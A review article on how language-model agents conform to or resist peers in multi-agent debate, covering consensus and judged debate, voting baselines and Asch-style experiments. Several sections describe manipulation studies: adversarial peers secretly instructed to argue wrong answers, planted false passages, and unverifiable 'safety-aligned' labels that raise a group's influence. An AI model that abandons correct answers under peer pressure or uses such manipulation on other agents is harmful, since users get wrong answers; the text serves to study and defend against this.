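# Conformity and Stubbornness Among Language Models in Multi-Agent Debate

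## What is multi-agent debate, and how are conformity and stubbornness measured?

Multi-agent debate is a technique in which several large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work on the same question and read each other's responses. Researchers use it to get better answers than a single model gives, and to help people check the work of models with more knowledge than they have. Each model in the debate is called an agent. The agents may be different models, but they are often copies of one model, which can still disagree because a model usually picks its words partly at random.

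*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) points out that those two purposes belong to different procedures. In a consensus debate, the agents try to agree on an answer, so the method relies on agents changing their answers. In a judged debate, each agent argues for its own answer in front of a judge and loses if it changes that answer.

### Consensus debate and judged debate

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set out the form of consensus debate that most later studies follow. They had copies of ChatGPT answer a question separately, added each copy's answer to the others' prompts, and asked for a revision. The shorter of their two revision prompts was "Based off the opinion of other agents, can you give an updated response". Most of their tests used three agents and two rounds. Accuracy on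 arithmetic problems rose from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8% after debate, and on grade-school mathematics from 77% to 85%. In some transcripts every agent began with a wrong answer but the group still reached the right one, so debate can do more than spread an answer that one agent already had.

In the same experiments, Du and colleagues found their agents rather "agreeable", perhaps because they were trained on instructions and human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more "stubborn" about their own solutions produced longer debates and better final answers.

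*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate, an older form of multi-agent debate, as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss.

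In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but can weigh the point once a debater raises it. If Alice had responded to Bali by proposing Hawaii instead, she would have lost, because Bali had already beaten her first answer.

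The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP. If both sides play perfectly, a debate lets the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. They say that experiments must determine whether the claim holds for real judges and real models. Debate is part of a wider research programme called scalable oversight, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes as the attempt to let a less capable evaluator oversee a more capable model. Judged debates reward debaters for holding their ground, so a count of changed answers is not very informative there. Overconfidence is a more useful measure.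 A debater is overconfident when it states a higher probability of being right, or of winning, than the facts warrant.

### One consensus debate, step by step

Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a word problem about a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The task is to find the total number of gems. The chest holds 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595. Suppose three agents get this problem.

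1. Each agent answers without seeing the others. Agent A says 595. Agents B and C both subtract 35 a second time when they count the emeralds, and say 560. (One of the agents in the published transcript makes this very slip.)
2. Each agent receives the other two answers, with the reasoning behind them.
3. Each agent answers again, and may keep its answer or change it.
4. After the last round, the answer that most agents give becomes the answer of the group.

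A vote straight after step 1 would have returned 560. If B reads A's working, finds its own mistake and switches, the debate improves the group's result to 595. The result stays wrong if no agent changes its answer. It also stays wrong if A gives in, though the group then looks more reliable because three agents agree instead of two. Debate can make the result worse only if the group starts with a correct majority. If A and B had both started with 595 and C with 560, the result would have become wrong if either A or B gave in to C.

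All of these outcomes turn up in practice. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, ran three copies of the model GLM-4.6 on 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions, and sorted the questions by what happened to the majority answer:

| | Majority right after debate | Majority wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
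| Majority right before debate | 146 | 6 |
| Majority wrong before debate | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.5%, although eleven group answers changed between right and wrong. The debate corrected about 10% of the wrong majorities and made only about 4% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy still fell slightly because there were three times as many right majorities as wrong ones before the debate.

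When Wynn and colleagues had three copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, debate each other, the group's accuracy fell from 33.6% to 24.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but rose from 43.6% to 46.4% on grade-school mathematics.

### Why voting helps, and what reading does to the vote

The "before" figures in these comparisons come from a majority vote without discussion. Debate should be measured against this baseline because several agents voting already do better than one, so a comparison with a single agent overstates the benefit of debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with majority voting on seven benchmarks, using five agents. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, a majority vote 76.9%, and the best debate format 73.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

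Du and colleagues had found the opposite, with debate ahead of voting by 81.8% to 69.0% in arithmetic and by 85% to 81% in school mathematics. Only the arithmetic lead exceeds the stated margins of error. The later comparison covers more tasks and several ways of arranging the debate, and Choi and colleagues add a formal model of belief updating in which discussion does not change the expected chance of a right answer. On this evidence, most of debate's apparent benefit came from having several agents rather than from their discussion.

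The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, explains why a silent vote should help. In the modern version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group chooses between two options by majority. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. Under those conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (in odd numbers), and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

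Take three agents that are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, and with five agents the figure is 83.7%. The gain comes from mistakes falling in different places, so that two agents can outvote the third. If the second and third agents merely copy the first, there is one opinion in the room and the majority is right 70% of the time. (With voters who are right less than half the time the theorem runs in reverse, and adding more of them makes the group worse.)

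Language models are not fully independent even before they exchange messages. Voters who never communicate can still make the same errors because they share evidence and habits of thought, and copies of one model share nearly everything. Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to err in the same way, and more so when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the fifteen had the right answer.

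Agents lose much of their remaining independence when they read one another's answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) estimated how many independent voters a group of three agents is equivalent to. Over repeated rounds of debate, the estimate came close to one. Agents that reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers kept substantially more of their independence.

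This does not necessarily make the group less accurate. An agent with a sound argument can persuade the other two, which cannot happen in a vote without discussion, and Batra and colleagues measured a small gain in accuracy over the initial vote. But it does make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. In the calculation above, when three independent agents all give the same answer, they are right about 93% of the time (0.343 out of 0.370). If two of the agents copied the first, they are right 70% of the time, and someone who sees only the final answers cannot tell the two groups apart. Batra and colleagues found that unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after agents reconsidered alone.

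### Measuring who gives way

Psychologists studied this kind of agreement long before language models existed. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which a student said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after most of the others in the room, who were all in on the experiment, had given the same wrong answer. People judging alone err less than 1% of the time. Under group pressure, 123 subjects went along with the error in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter of them never did. A single opponent had little effect, but three were enough for nearly the full effect. Having one ally who answered truthfully cut the errors by three quarters. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in Switzerland, with an error rate of 33%, or 25% when subjects were paid for correct answers.

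Studies of language models borrow Asch's experimental design and the term conformity, which in the broad sense means changing one's answer to match that of other agents. They also use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to favor agreement over accuracy. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) recounts that researchers first studied sycophancy between models and people, and only later among models. The comparison with Asch is limited because his subjects could see the lines they were judging. A model that has only partial recall of a fact has much less evidence of its own, and its peers' agreement may be the best evidence available to it.

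The first thing to record about a changed answer is its direction. A harmful flip is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, and a beneficial flip is a change from a wrong answer to a correct one. Agents also move from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't change accuracy but can still create agreement. Researchers report harmful flips as a share of initially correct answers and beneficial flips as a share of initially wrong ones, as *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) does.

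A model may flip, or change its answer, even without peer influence. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked the same science questions three times in identical form, without showing any other agent's answer, and 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. A careful study therefore includes a no-peer control, in which the model reconsiders its answer without seeing anyone else's, and attributes to peers only the changes beyond that level.

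*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) defines two measures for live debates. Both cover only cases where an agent and its one peer gave different answers in the previous round. Conformity, in this narrower sense, is the share of these disagreements after which the agent gives the peer's previous answer. Obstinacy is the share after which it repeats its own. Suppose an agent disagrees with its peer ten times, then adopts the peer's answer six times, keeps its own three times and gives a new answer once. Its conformity is 0.6 and its obstinacy is 0.3.

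Conformity and obstinacy need not add up to one. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics, conformity was 0.386 and obstinacy 0.217, so after about 40% of the disagreements the agent gave neither its own earlier answer nor its peer's. Conformity was higher than obstinacy in most of the cases that Choi and colleagues measured. Neither figure depends on who was right, so a conformity of 0.6 can be excellent if the peer was correct every time the agent adopted its answer.

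Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, script the peers' answers to measure separately how a model responds to wrong peers and to correct ones. The model first answers every question alone. For each question it got right, it is then told that several peers all chose the same wrong answer, and its resistance is the share of correct answers it keeps. For each question it got wrong, it is told that the peers all chose the correct answer, and its receptivity is the share of errors it corrects. For example, a model that first answers 70 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, then keeps 56 of its correct answers and corrects 18 of its errors, has a resistance of 0.8 (56/70) and a receptivity of 0.6 (18/30).

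Hussain and Nielbo define conformity as the share of correct answers that a model gives up in favour of its peers' wrong answer. Choi and colleagues also count moves towards the correct answer, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared directly. Hussain and Nielbo's conformity and resistance rates do not add up to 100%, because in 2–9% of cases the model gives a third answer or declines to answer.

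A high or low score on any one of these scales is hard to call good or bad. Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers during debate at nearly the same rate (0.705 and 0.726, respectively), but the Llama group lost 8.46% of its correct majorities and the Sonnet group lost 2.15%. A model that never changes its answer avoids adopting its peers' mistakes, but its peers can't correct its own mistakes either. Hussain and Nielbo borrow a distinction from 1960s psychology between independence, which means judging each claim on its merits, and anticonformity, which means refusing to change one's answer. Both produce the same behaviour when the peers are always wrong, as they were on Asch's critical trials, so an experimenter can tell them apart only by including trials where the peers are right.

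## What makes a model abandon a correct answer?

In a live debate, it is hard to tell why a model gave up a correct answer. It may have faced a good argument or a large disagreeing majority, often both, and the peers' answers change from run to run. With scripted peers, an experimenter can separate these causes by changing one thing about the peers at a time and counting how many correct answers the model gives up.

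Hussain and Nielbo credit two 2025 studies with establishing the effect in language models. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues adapted Asch's experiment in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, and Weng, Chen and Wang built a test called BenchForm in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*.

### Twenty-three models and four wrong peers

Hussain and Nielbo ran their own experiment on 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from 19 model families. They used 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 427 much harder ones in biology, physics and chemistry from GPQA, and 4,326 short factual questions without answer options from SimpleQA. The models answered only 9.4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly on their own.

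After a model answered a question correctly alone, the experimenters asked it again, adding a few lines that quoted four other AI assistants, all giving the same wrong answer ("The answer is A", "I believe it is A", and so on). For SimpleQA, GPT-4o-mini wrote one plausible wrong answer per question. The experimenters switched off any "thinking" mode, so the tested model had to reply with a letter or a short answer without reasoning first.

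They then varied the number of peers and what the peers said. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that a model swapped for the peers' wrong answer, averaged over the 23 models.

| What the model read | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong peers and one correct | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong peers, plain statement | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
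| Four wrong peers, each "absolutely certain" | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong peers, with a one-line reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

Models vary widely around these averages. When four peers gave wrong answers, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat abandoned 1.8% of its correct MMLU answers, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat abandoned 83.7%.

The new answers are good evidence that the peers caused the changes, and not just the presence of extra text in the prompt. When models abandoned a correct answer, they switched to the one their peers had named between 84% and 89% of the time. A model that was only distracted by extra text would spread its multiple-choice errors over three wrong options and pick the peers' option about a third of the time. The experiment has no control in which the model reads irrelevant text instead.

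### Numbers and dissent

A single wrong peer has about half the effect of four on MMLU, and more than half on the other two sets. In Asch's experiments, by contrast, one opponent had little effect on the students. When a model has only one peer, that peer's answer is half of the answers it sees.

It matters much less when other peers disagree with it. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one agent read the answers and reasons of five peers and then decide for the group. Some of the peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong option, and the rest answered honestly. When all the agents were copies of GPT-4o, the deciding agent's accuracy on the social-science questions of MMLU-Pro changed as follows:

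| Adversaries among the five peers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 41.5 |

Most of the loss came once the adversaries held a majority. The other models followed much the same pattern, though the loss began earlier for Qwen2.5-7B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of this deference is obedience to the prompt, which told the deciding agent to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents".

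In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, replacing one of four wrong peers with a correct one lowered conformity by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU and by 16 on SimpleQA. Seeing the right answer seems to matter more than facing a smaller majority. When the fourth peer instead gave a different wrong answer, which also left a majority of three, models kept hardly more of their correct answers than they did against a unanimous group.

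In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found no such benefit from a single ally. They tested twelve open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, counting only questions that the model had answered correctly alone. Seven scripted peers each gave only an answer letter. The models switched to the peers' wrong answer in 13.3% of cases when all seven peers were wrong and in 14.1% when one was correct, a difference that chance could easily explain.

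The two results are closer than they look. One ally faces six opponents in Soffer and colleagues' study, but only three in Hussain and Nielbo's. The models also differ in size. All four of Soffer and colleagues' models with 27 billion parameters or more conformed slightly less when they had one ally, but five of the eight smaller ones conformed more. With two allies against five opponents, the larger models' conformity had fallen from 7.1% to 4.3%, a drop of about 40%. Hussain and Nielbo found a drop of about a third on MMLU with one ally against three opponents. The smaller models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until the allies came close to outnumbering its supporters.

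### Certainty and reasons

Peers who claimed to be "absolutely certain" persuaded less than peers who simply gave their answer. This held on all three question sets and in at least 21 of the 23 models. On SimpleQA, the persuasion rate fell from 71.0% to 58.3%. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat professed confidence as a reason for suspicion, but they did not test that explanation. They also tried only one wording, so the effect may be specific to that wording.

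When peers gave a reason, conformity rose slightly, by 2.1 points on MMLU, 0.1 on GPQA and 3.2 on SimpleQA. It rose in only 14, 12 and 16 of the 23 models, respectively. The reason given for every question was "It aligns with the standard interpretation." Hussain and Nielbo conclude that the content a peer offers is what changes an answer, but this sentence has almost no content. The comparison shows that an empty justification adds little to a bare assertion, but not what a real argument for a wrong answer would do. Hao and colleagues' experiment with constructed wrong reasoning addresses that question more directly.

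### Competence and size

A model's knowledge predicts its conformity better than anything its peers say. Hussain and Nielbo averaged the 23 models' results within each of MMLU's 57 subjects and found a correlation of −0.92 between conformity and accuracy, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The models gave way more often in subjects where they were less accurate. When individual models were compared instead of subjects, the correlation was weaker, at −0.64 on MMLU and −0.49 on GPQA. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 40% of the variation in conformity between models on MMLU (0.64 squared is 0.41), which leaves much of the difference between models such as Yi and DeepSeek unexplained.

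Hussain and Nielbo argue that a model abandons a correct answer when it cannot check the answer itself. In SimpleQA, conformity was 77.5% when the answer was a number, 74.4% when it was a date, and 59.8% when it was a person's name. A model that only half remembers a date has little to check it against. A model's resistance on one kind of question is also a poor predictor of its resistance on another. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, the model least likely to abandon correct answers on both multiple-choice sets, still abandoned 63.0% of its correct SimpleQA answers.

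This pattern is partly sensible, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the agreement of four peers counts as ten-to-one evidence for their answer. A model that starts out 99 to 1 in favour of its own answer still prefers it afterwards, by about 10 to 1, but a model that starts at only 3 to 1 should now prefer the peers' answer. Both models start with the correct answer and weigh the same evidence in the same way, yet the second ends up wrong. Its mistake is to treat four assertions as such strong evidence, and it can't learn from the exchange how reliable its peers are.

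"Checking" should be used carefully as an explanation, because a model that must answer immediately cannot work anything out. Hussain and Nielbo sorted the MMLU subjects into 20 where the answer can be derived, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend on recall. In a sample of questions, models that answered immediately kept 70.7% of their correct answers in the first group and 76.3% in the second. If an answer were protected simply because it could be derived, the first figure would be higher. The derivable subjects were harder for these models (66.0% accuracy against 79.2%), so the models conformed more in the subjects where they were less able to answer correctly without working.

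When Soffer and colleagues asked their models to explain their reasoning before answering, conformity to a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer fell from 13.3% to 6.7%.

Model size barely predicted conformity in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment. The correlation between conformity and the number of parameters a model uses for each word was 0.01 on MMLU, 0.10 on GPQA and 0.18 on SimpleQA, none of them distinguishable from zero. Apertus-70B gave up 19.5% of its correct MMLU answers, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion parameters for each word, gave up 3.4%. Similarly, in *Silent Dissent* (2026), 8% of the agents built on Qwen3.5-4B gave in to a majority, compared with 39% of those built on the much larger Qwen3.6-27B.

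Other results do show an effect of model size. According to Soffer and colleagues, Weng, Chen and Wang found that a measure of independence rose from 19.6% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 to 57.6% in the 72-billion-parameter version. In Soffer and colleagues' own data, larger models tended to conform less, but the link was too weak to be sure of when models answered immediately (a rank correlation of −0.47 over twelve models). It was strong when they reasoned first (−0.78).

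These findings are compatible if larger models yield less only when they also know more. Within one family and generation, the larger model usually knows more, so it yields less. But Hussain and Nielbo's models came out between 2023 and 2026, when small models improved so much that parameter count became a poor guide to what a model knows.

### Lucky guesses

Some of the measured conformity comes from models abandoning lucky guesses. A model that picks at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. The experiment records these guesses as correct answers, although the model has no basis for keeping them.

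A model's accuracy can be used to estimate how many of its correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. The models averaged 36.9% on GPQA, which makes *k* about 0.16. Guesses on the remaining 84% of questions contribute 21 percentage points of accuracy, so about 57% of the correct answers (0.21 out of 0.369) are lucky. That matches Hussain and Nielbo's upper estimate for GPQA. Their figure for MMLU is about 12%.

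To separate knowledge from lucky guesses, they singled out the correct answers that a model had also kept against a single wrong peer. Four wrong peers overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, compared with 73.4% and 84.0% of the other correct answers. The filter is rough because it keeps some guesses and excludes answers that a model knew but gave up to one peer. Still, it suggests that more than a third of the GPQA effect comes from answers the models held very weakly, and that four wrong peers can still overturn about a seventh of the firmer MMLU answers.

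Guessing may also exaggerate the link between competence and conformity, since more of a weaker model's correct answers are lucky guesses. Among the filtered answers, however, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its conformity is almost unchanged on MMLU (−0.62) and somewhat weaker on GPQA (−0.40).

### Peers of the model's own kind

The peers in these experiments had no identity beyond "assistant" or "participant". Soffer and colleagues added an identity through a sentence in the model's instructions and a label on each peer's answer. In one version, the model was told it belonged to "Group Blue", and the peers were labeled as Group Blue or Group Green. In another, the model was told it was an AI assistant, and the peers were labeled as AI assistants or humans. In a third, the peers were labeled as members of the model's own family or the GPT family. Everything else stayed the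 same, including the seven wrong letters. Without labels, conformity was 13.3%.

| Labels | All peers from the model's own group (%) | All peers from the other group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI or human | 17.4 | 11.8* |
| Own family or GPT | 16.4* | 6.9 |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from the 13.3% without labels.

Models followed a wrong majority somewhat more when it came from their own group and usually much less when it came from the other group. The drop was largest when the groups were defined by colours, which carry no information. Soffer and colleagues compare this with a 1990 experiment by the psychologist Dominic Abrams and his colleagues, in which people's conformity was 32% without groups, 58% with their own group and 8% with the other. The models' conformity changed in the same directions, but it rose by only three or four points with their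 own group.

Ten of the twelve models showed the increase for peers of the same family, but it was not significant over all twelve. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed so much without labels (40.8%) that every label lowered its rate. The increase is significant when that model is excluded.

Humans were the only out-group that models did not clearly discount. Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations that their data cannot separate. Training may teach models to take human input seriously, or models may already assume that unlabelled "participants" in a study are human, so the human label would add no information. The same wrong answer was still more persuasive when it came from seven AI assistants than from seven people.

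Labels also changed the effect of a correct ally. Average conformity was 16.7% when the model faced a unanimous wrong group of its own kind, but rose to 21.4% when six peers from its own group were wrong and one from the other group was correct. Because the correct answer came from the other group, seeing it made the model less likely to give it.

Claims of trustworthiness swayed models more than group names did. When the labels described all the wrong peers as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited", without giving the model's own status, conformity was 19.6%. It was 6.2% when the labels described them as unaligned or unaudited. Conformity was highest, at 35.8%, when the model and six wrong peers all had the credential and the one correct peer lacked it. The model had no way to verify these labels, so in a real system an agent could gain influence just by claiming such a status.

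Most of the effect of group identity disappeared when the models explained their reasoning before answering. Average conformity was then 8.1% for their own group and 5.6% for the other, neither reliably different from the 6.7% without labels. Models therefore seem to use identity as a shortcut when they have to answer immediately, though a small effect of the colours remained even with reasoning.

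### Length, style and apparent expertise

Ko and colleagues also varied how the adversaries argued. To test length, they had one of the five peers defend a wrong answer with arguments ranging from one sentence to three paragraphs. The effect depended heavily on the task. On MMLU-Pro, the longest arguments, compared with the shortest, lowered accuracy by less than two points for Qwen2.5-14B and less than three for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The largest losses came on BBQ, a test of social bias that asks questions about people in short scenes. Some scenes give enough information to answer, while for others the correct answer is that one cannot tell. On scenes about race and ethnicity, longer arguments lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 91.4% to 81.2% when the text gave enough information, but accuracy stayed at 96.3% when it did not.

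One of Ko and colleagues' examples suggests why long arguments do more harm where the facts are plain. Two people visit a crisis centre, a man who has just started getting counselling and a woman who is "an experienced therapist". The question is who provides counselling. The adversary argued in five sentences that the text did not contain enough information, and the deciding agent agreed, saying that the text never explicitly states that she counselled the man. A long argument can make nearly any clear statement look uncertain, but it is harder to argue at length for a definite answer that the text does not support.

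An argument's style had different effects from its length. One adversary stressed its credentials, another its logic, and a third an emotional appeal. None of these styles made an adversary more effective against Qwen2.5-7B, and occasionally they made it less effective. Against Qwen2.5-14B, appeals to credibility and logic lowered scores further on MMLU-Pro, and all three styles lowered scores by up to seven points on the BBQ scenes that leave the question open. Style made no difference on the scenes with a clear answer, where length had mattered.

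Another experiment also suggests that longer or more rhetorical text is not generally more persuasive. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave single models false passages in eight styles, including clickbait, propaganda and satire. A false passage on the question's topic lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points, but no style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third, and longer passages were slightly less harmful. The passages were background text rather than peers' opinions, so the comparison with debate is indirect.

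Ko and colleagues call their last factor perceived expertise. The deciding agent never learned which model had written an argument, so any impression of expertise had to come from the text. The researchers used three adversaries and varied the model that wrote their arguments. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, in per cent.

| Model behind the three adversaries | Qwen2.5-7B decides | Qwen2.5-14B decides |
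|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.6 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o | 25.2 | 35.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.8 | 31.5 |

Within the Qwen family, the larger model was the more damaging adversary, but GPT-4o did less damage than Qwen2.5-14B despite being generally more capable. Ko and colleagues infer that arguments work better on a model of the same family. That would fit the findings on group labels, but no labels were present here, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did almost as much damage to Qwen2.5-14B as copies of itself did. A simpler reading is that some models write more convincing arguments for wrong answers than others, and that general ability only roughly predicts which ones.

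### Speaking last

In many debates the agents take turns, so their order may matter. Becker and colleagues ran debates among three copies of the same model, testing Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B separately. The agents spoke in the same order in every round. One agent, randomly placed first, second or last, had read a false passage relevant to the question. It had no instruction to deceive and took part like the others.

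Becker and colleagues then looked at agents that had not read the passage and disagreed with the misinformed agent, which had read it. A round later, these agents had switched to the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first, depending on the model and the task.

Recency is the obvious explanation, since the next round begins right after the last speaker's answer. Selection may also contribute. If the misinformed agent speaks first, the others can read its answer before giving their own. Those that still disagree have already rejected that answer once, so they are probably harder to persuade.

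The misinformed agent had more influence than an ordinary agent because it disagreed with its peers more often and sometimes spoke last. In the first round, it disagreed with 50% to 93% of its peers, compared with 7% to 39% for an ordinary agent. Peers that disagreed with it were no more likely to adopt its answer than that of an ordinary dissenting agent.

Some rules for ending a debate give the last speaker more influence. In Becker and colleagues' "consensus" condition, the group's answer is whatever the last speaker holds at the end. With one misinformed agent, a vote was 6 to 13 points more accurate than this rule for all three models on moral judgments, and for GPT-OSS on a test of common sense. The difference came mainly from debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last. Voting removes the last speaker's advantage but does not undo any persuasion that happened earlier in the debate.

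### The strongest models of late 2026

No experiment found so far tests the strongest models of late 2026 in the same way, with scripted wrong peers and questions that have a checkable answer. The nearest evidence on accuracy comes from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Ko and colleagues had it answer after reading responses from five peers based on GPT-4o. On BBQ scenes about race and ethnicity in which the text settles the answer, its accuracy fell from 99.5% when no peers were adversarial to 71.7% when all five were. On scenes that leave the question open, it fell from 99.0% to 27.8%. Reasoning did not prevent large losses, at least when the prompt asked the model to rely on its peers.

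Newer models do respond to peers on questions of judgment. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), models including GPT-6 versions, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet made estimates for a financial audit, and a peer's view shifted the estimate in eleven of the twelve model settings. An audit estimate has a range of defensible values, so a model can shift its estimate without giving up a correct answer.

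*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) comes closest to Asch's design. It tested GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 4 Argon and 3.8 Flash on ten sentences with a missing word. One included the phrase "______ destruction of the rainforest", which GPT-6 Luna most often completed with "relentless". Each model filled each blank 100 times, which showed the words it favoured and how strongly. It then chose between pairs of words (with two filler options), first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. The paper measures how much more often the model picked that word after reading about the others' choices.

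All six models moved towards the group. When the model also used the group's word on its own, the share of choices for that word rose by 22 percentage points with one participant and by 49 with ten. Nearly all the increase had occurred by the fifth participant. With ten participants, the rise ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The shift shrank as the group's word became less plausible to the model. With ten participants, it was 30 points for a word that the model had never produced but that kept roughly the same sentence meaning, 24 for one that kept part of the meaning, and zero for one that changed it. No model moved more than two points towards a word that changed the meaning, however many participants chose it.

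These sentences have no single right answer, so switching from "relentless" to a near-synonym doesn't make a model's answer worse. The closest thing to a wrong answer here is a word that changes the meaning, and all six models resisted such words. This matches the pattern in the open-weight models, where peers had the most influence on answers that a model held weakly. We can't tell from this result how often frontier models would abandon correct answers to questions that are hard for them.

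## How much of the agreement comes from persuasion?

Suppose an agent answers B, reads that two peers chose C, and answers C in the next round. Their reasoning may have convinced it, or it may have deferred to them without weighing any reasons. It may also have switched only because it was asked the question again. The transcript looks much the same in all three cases, because the agent usually writes an argument for C whatever made it switch.

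### The no-peer control

A no-peer control helps to separate these causes. The experimenter records an agent's first answer, then continues from that point in several separate model calls so that one continuation cannot affect another. In the control, the agent sees only its own first answer and a request to reconsider. In a second condition it also sees its peers' answers, and in a third it sees their reasoning as well.

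The changes most likely to come from persuasion by argument are those that appear only when the agent reads its peers' reasoning. This excludes changes that also happen in the control, which peers cannot have caused, and changes that also happen when the agent sees only its peers' answers, without any arguments.

The versions must otherwise match, including in their wording. Hao and colleagues found that, without peers, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers to 198 graduate-level science questions when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. If researchers asked debaters to reconsider but asked control agents only to answer again, they would count that difference as peer influence.

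### Five copies of GPT-4o

The main experiment used five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. The copies disagreed on 1,048 of the questions, and the analysis covers the 1,040 with complete records. With five agents per question, that gives 5,200 cases. Agents changed their answer in 37.0% of these cases when they saw no peer responses, in 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and in 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. A study without the no-peer control would have attributed the full 50.6% to the peers, nearly four times the 13.6 percentage points they added.

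The table sorts the cases by how much the agent had to see before it changed its answer. The second and third rows include only cases where the agent switched to an answer that a peer had given.

| What the agent saw | Cases | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer only | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

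In another 1,687 cases the agent never changed its answer, and 143 cases fit none of these groups. Agents kept their answer in the control in 3,277 cases. In 960 of those (29.3%), they adopted a peer's answer once they saw the bare answers, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity.

In 3,513 cases the agent changed its answer in at least one version. In 55% of these cases it changed without any peers, in 27% it needed to see only the peers' answers, and in 14% it needed their reasoning. Argument therefore seems to account for a small share of the changes on these questions. The 14% could be too low, because good reasons may also have influenced agents that would have switched after seeing the answers alone. It could also be too high, because each version ran only once per case and some of those agents may have changed their answer by chance. GPT-4o is also least steady on disputed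 questions, which make up about a fifth of the full set.

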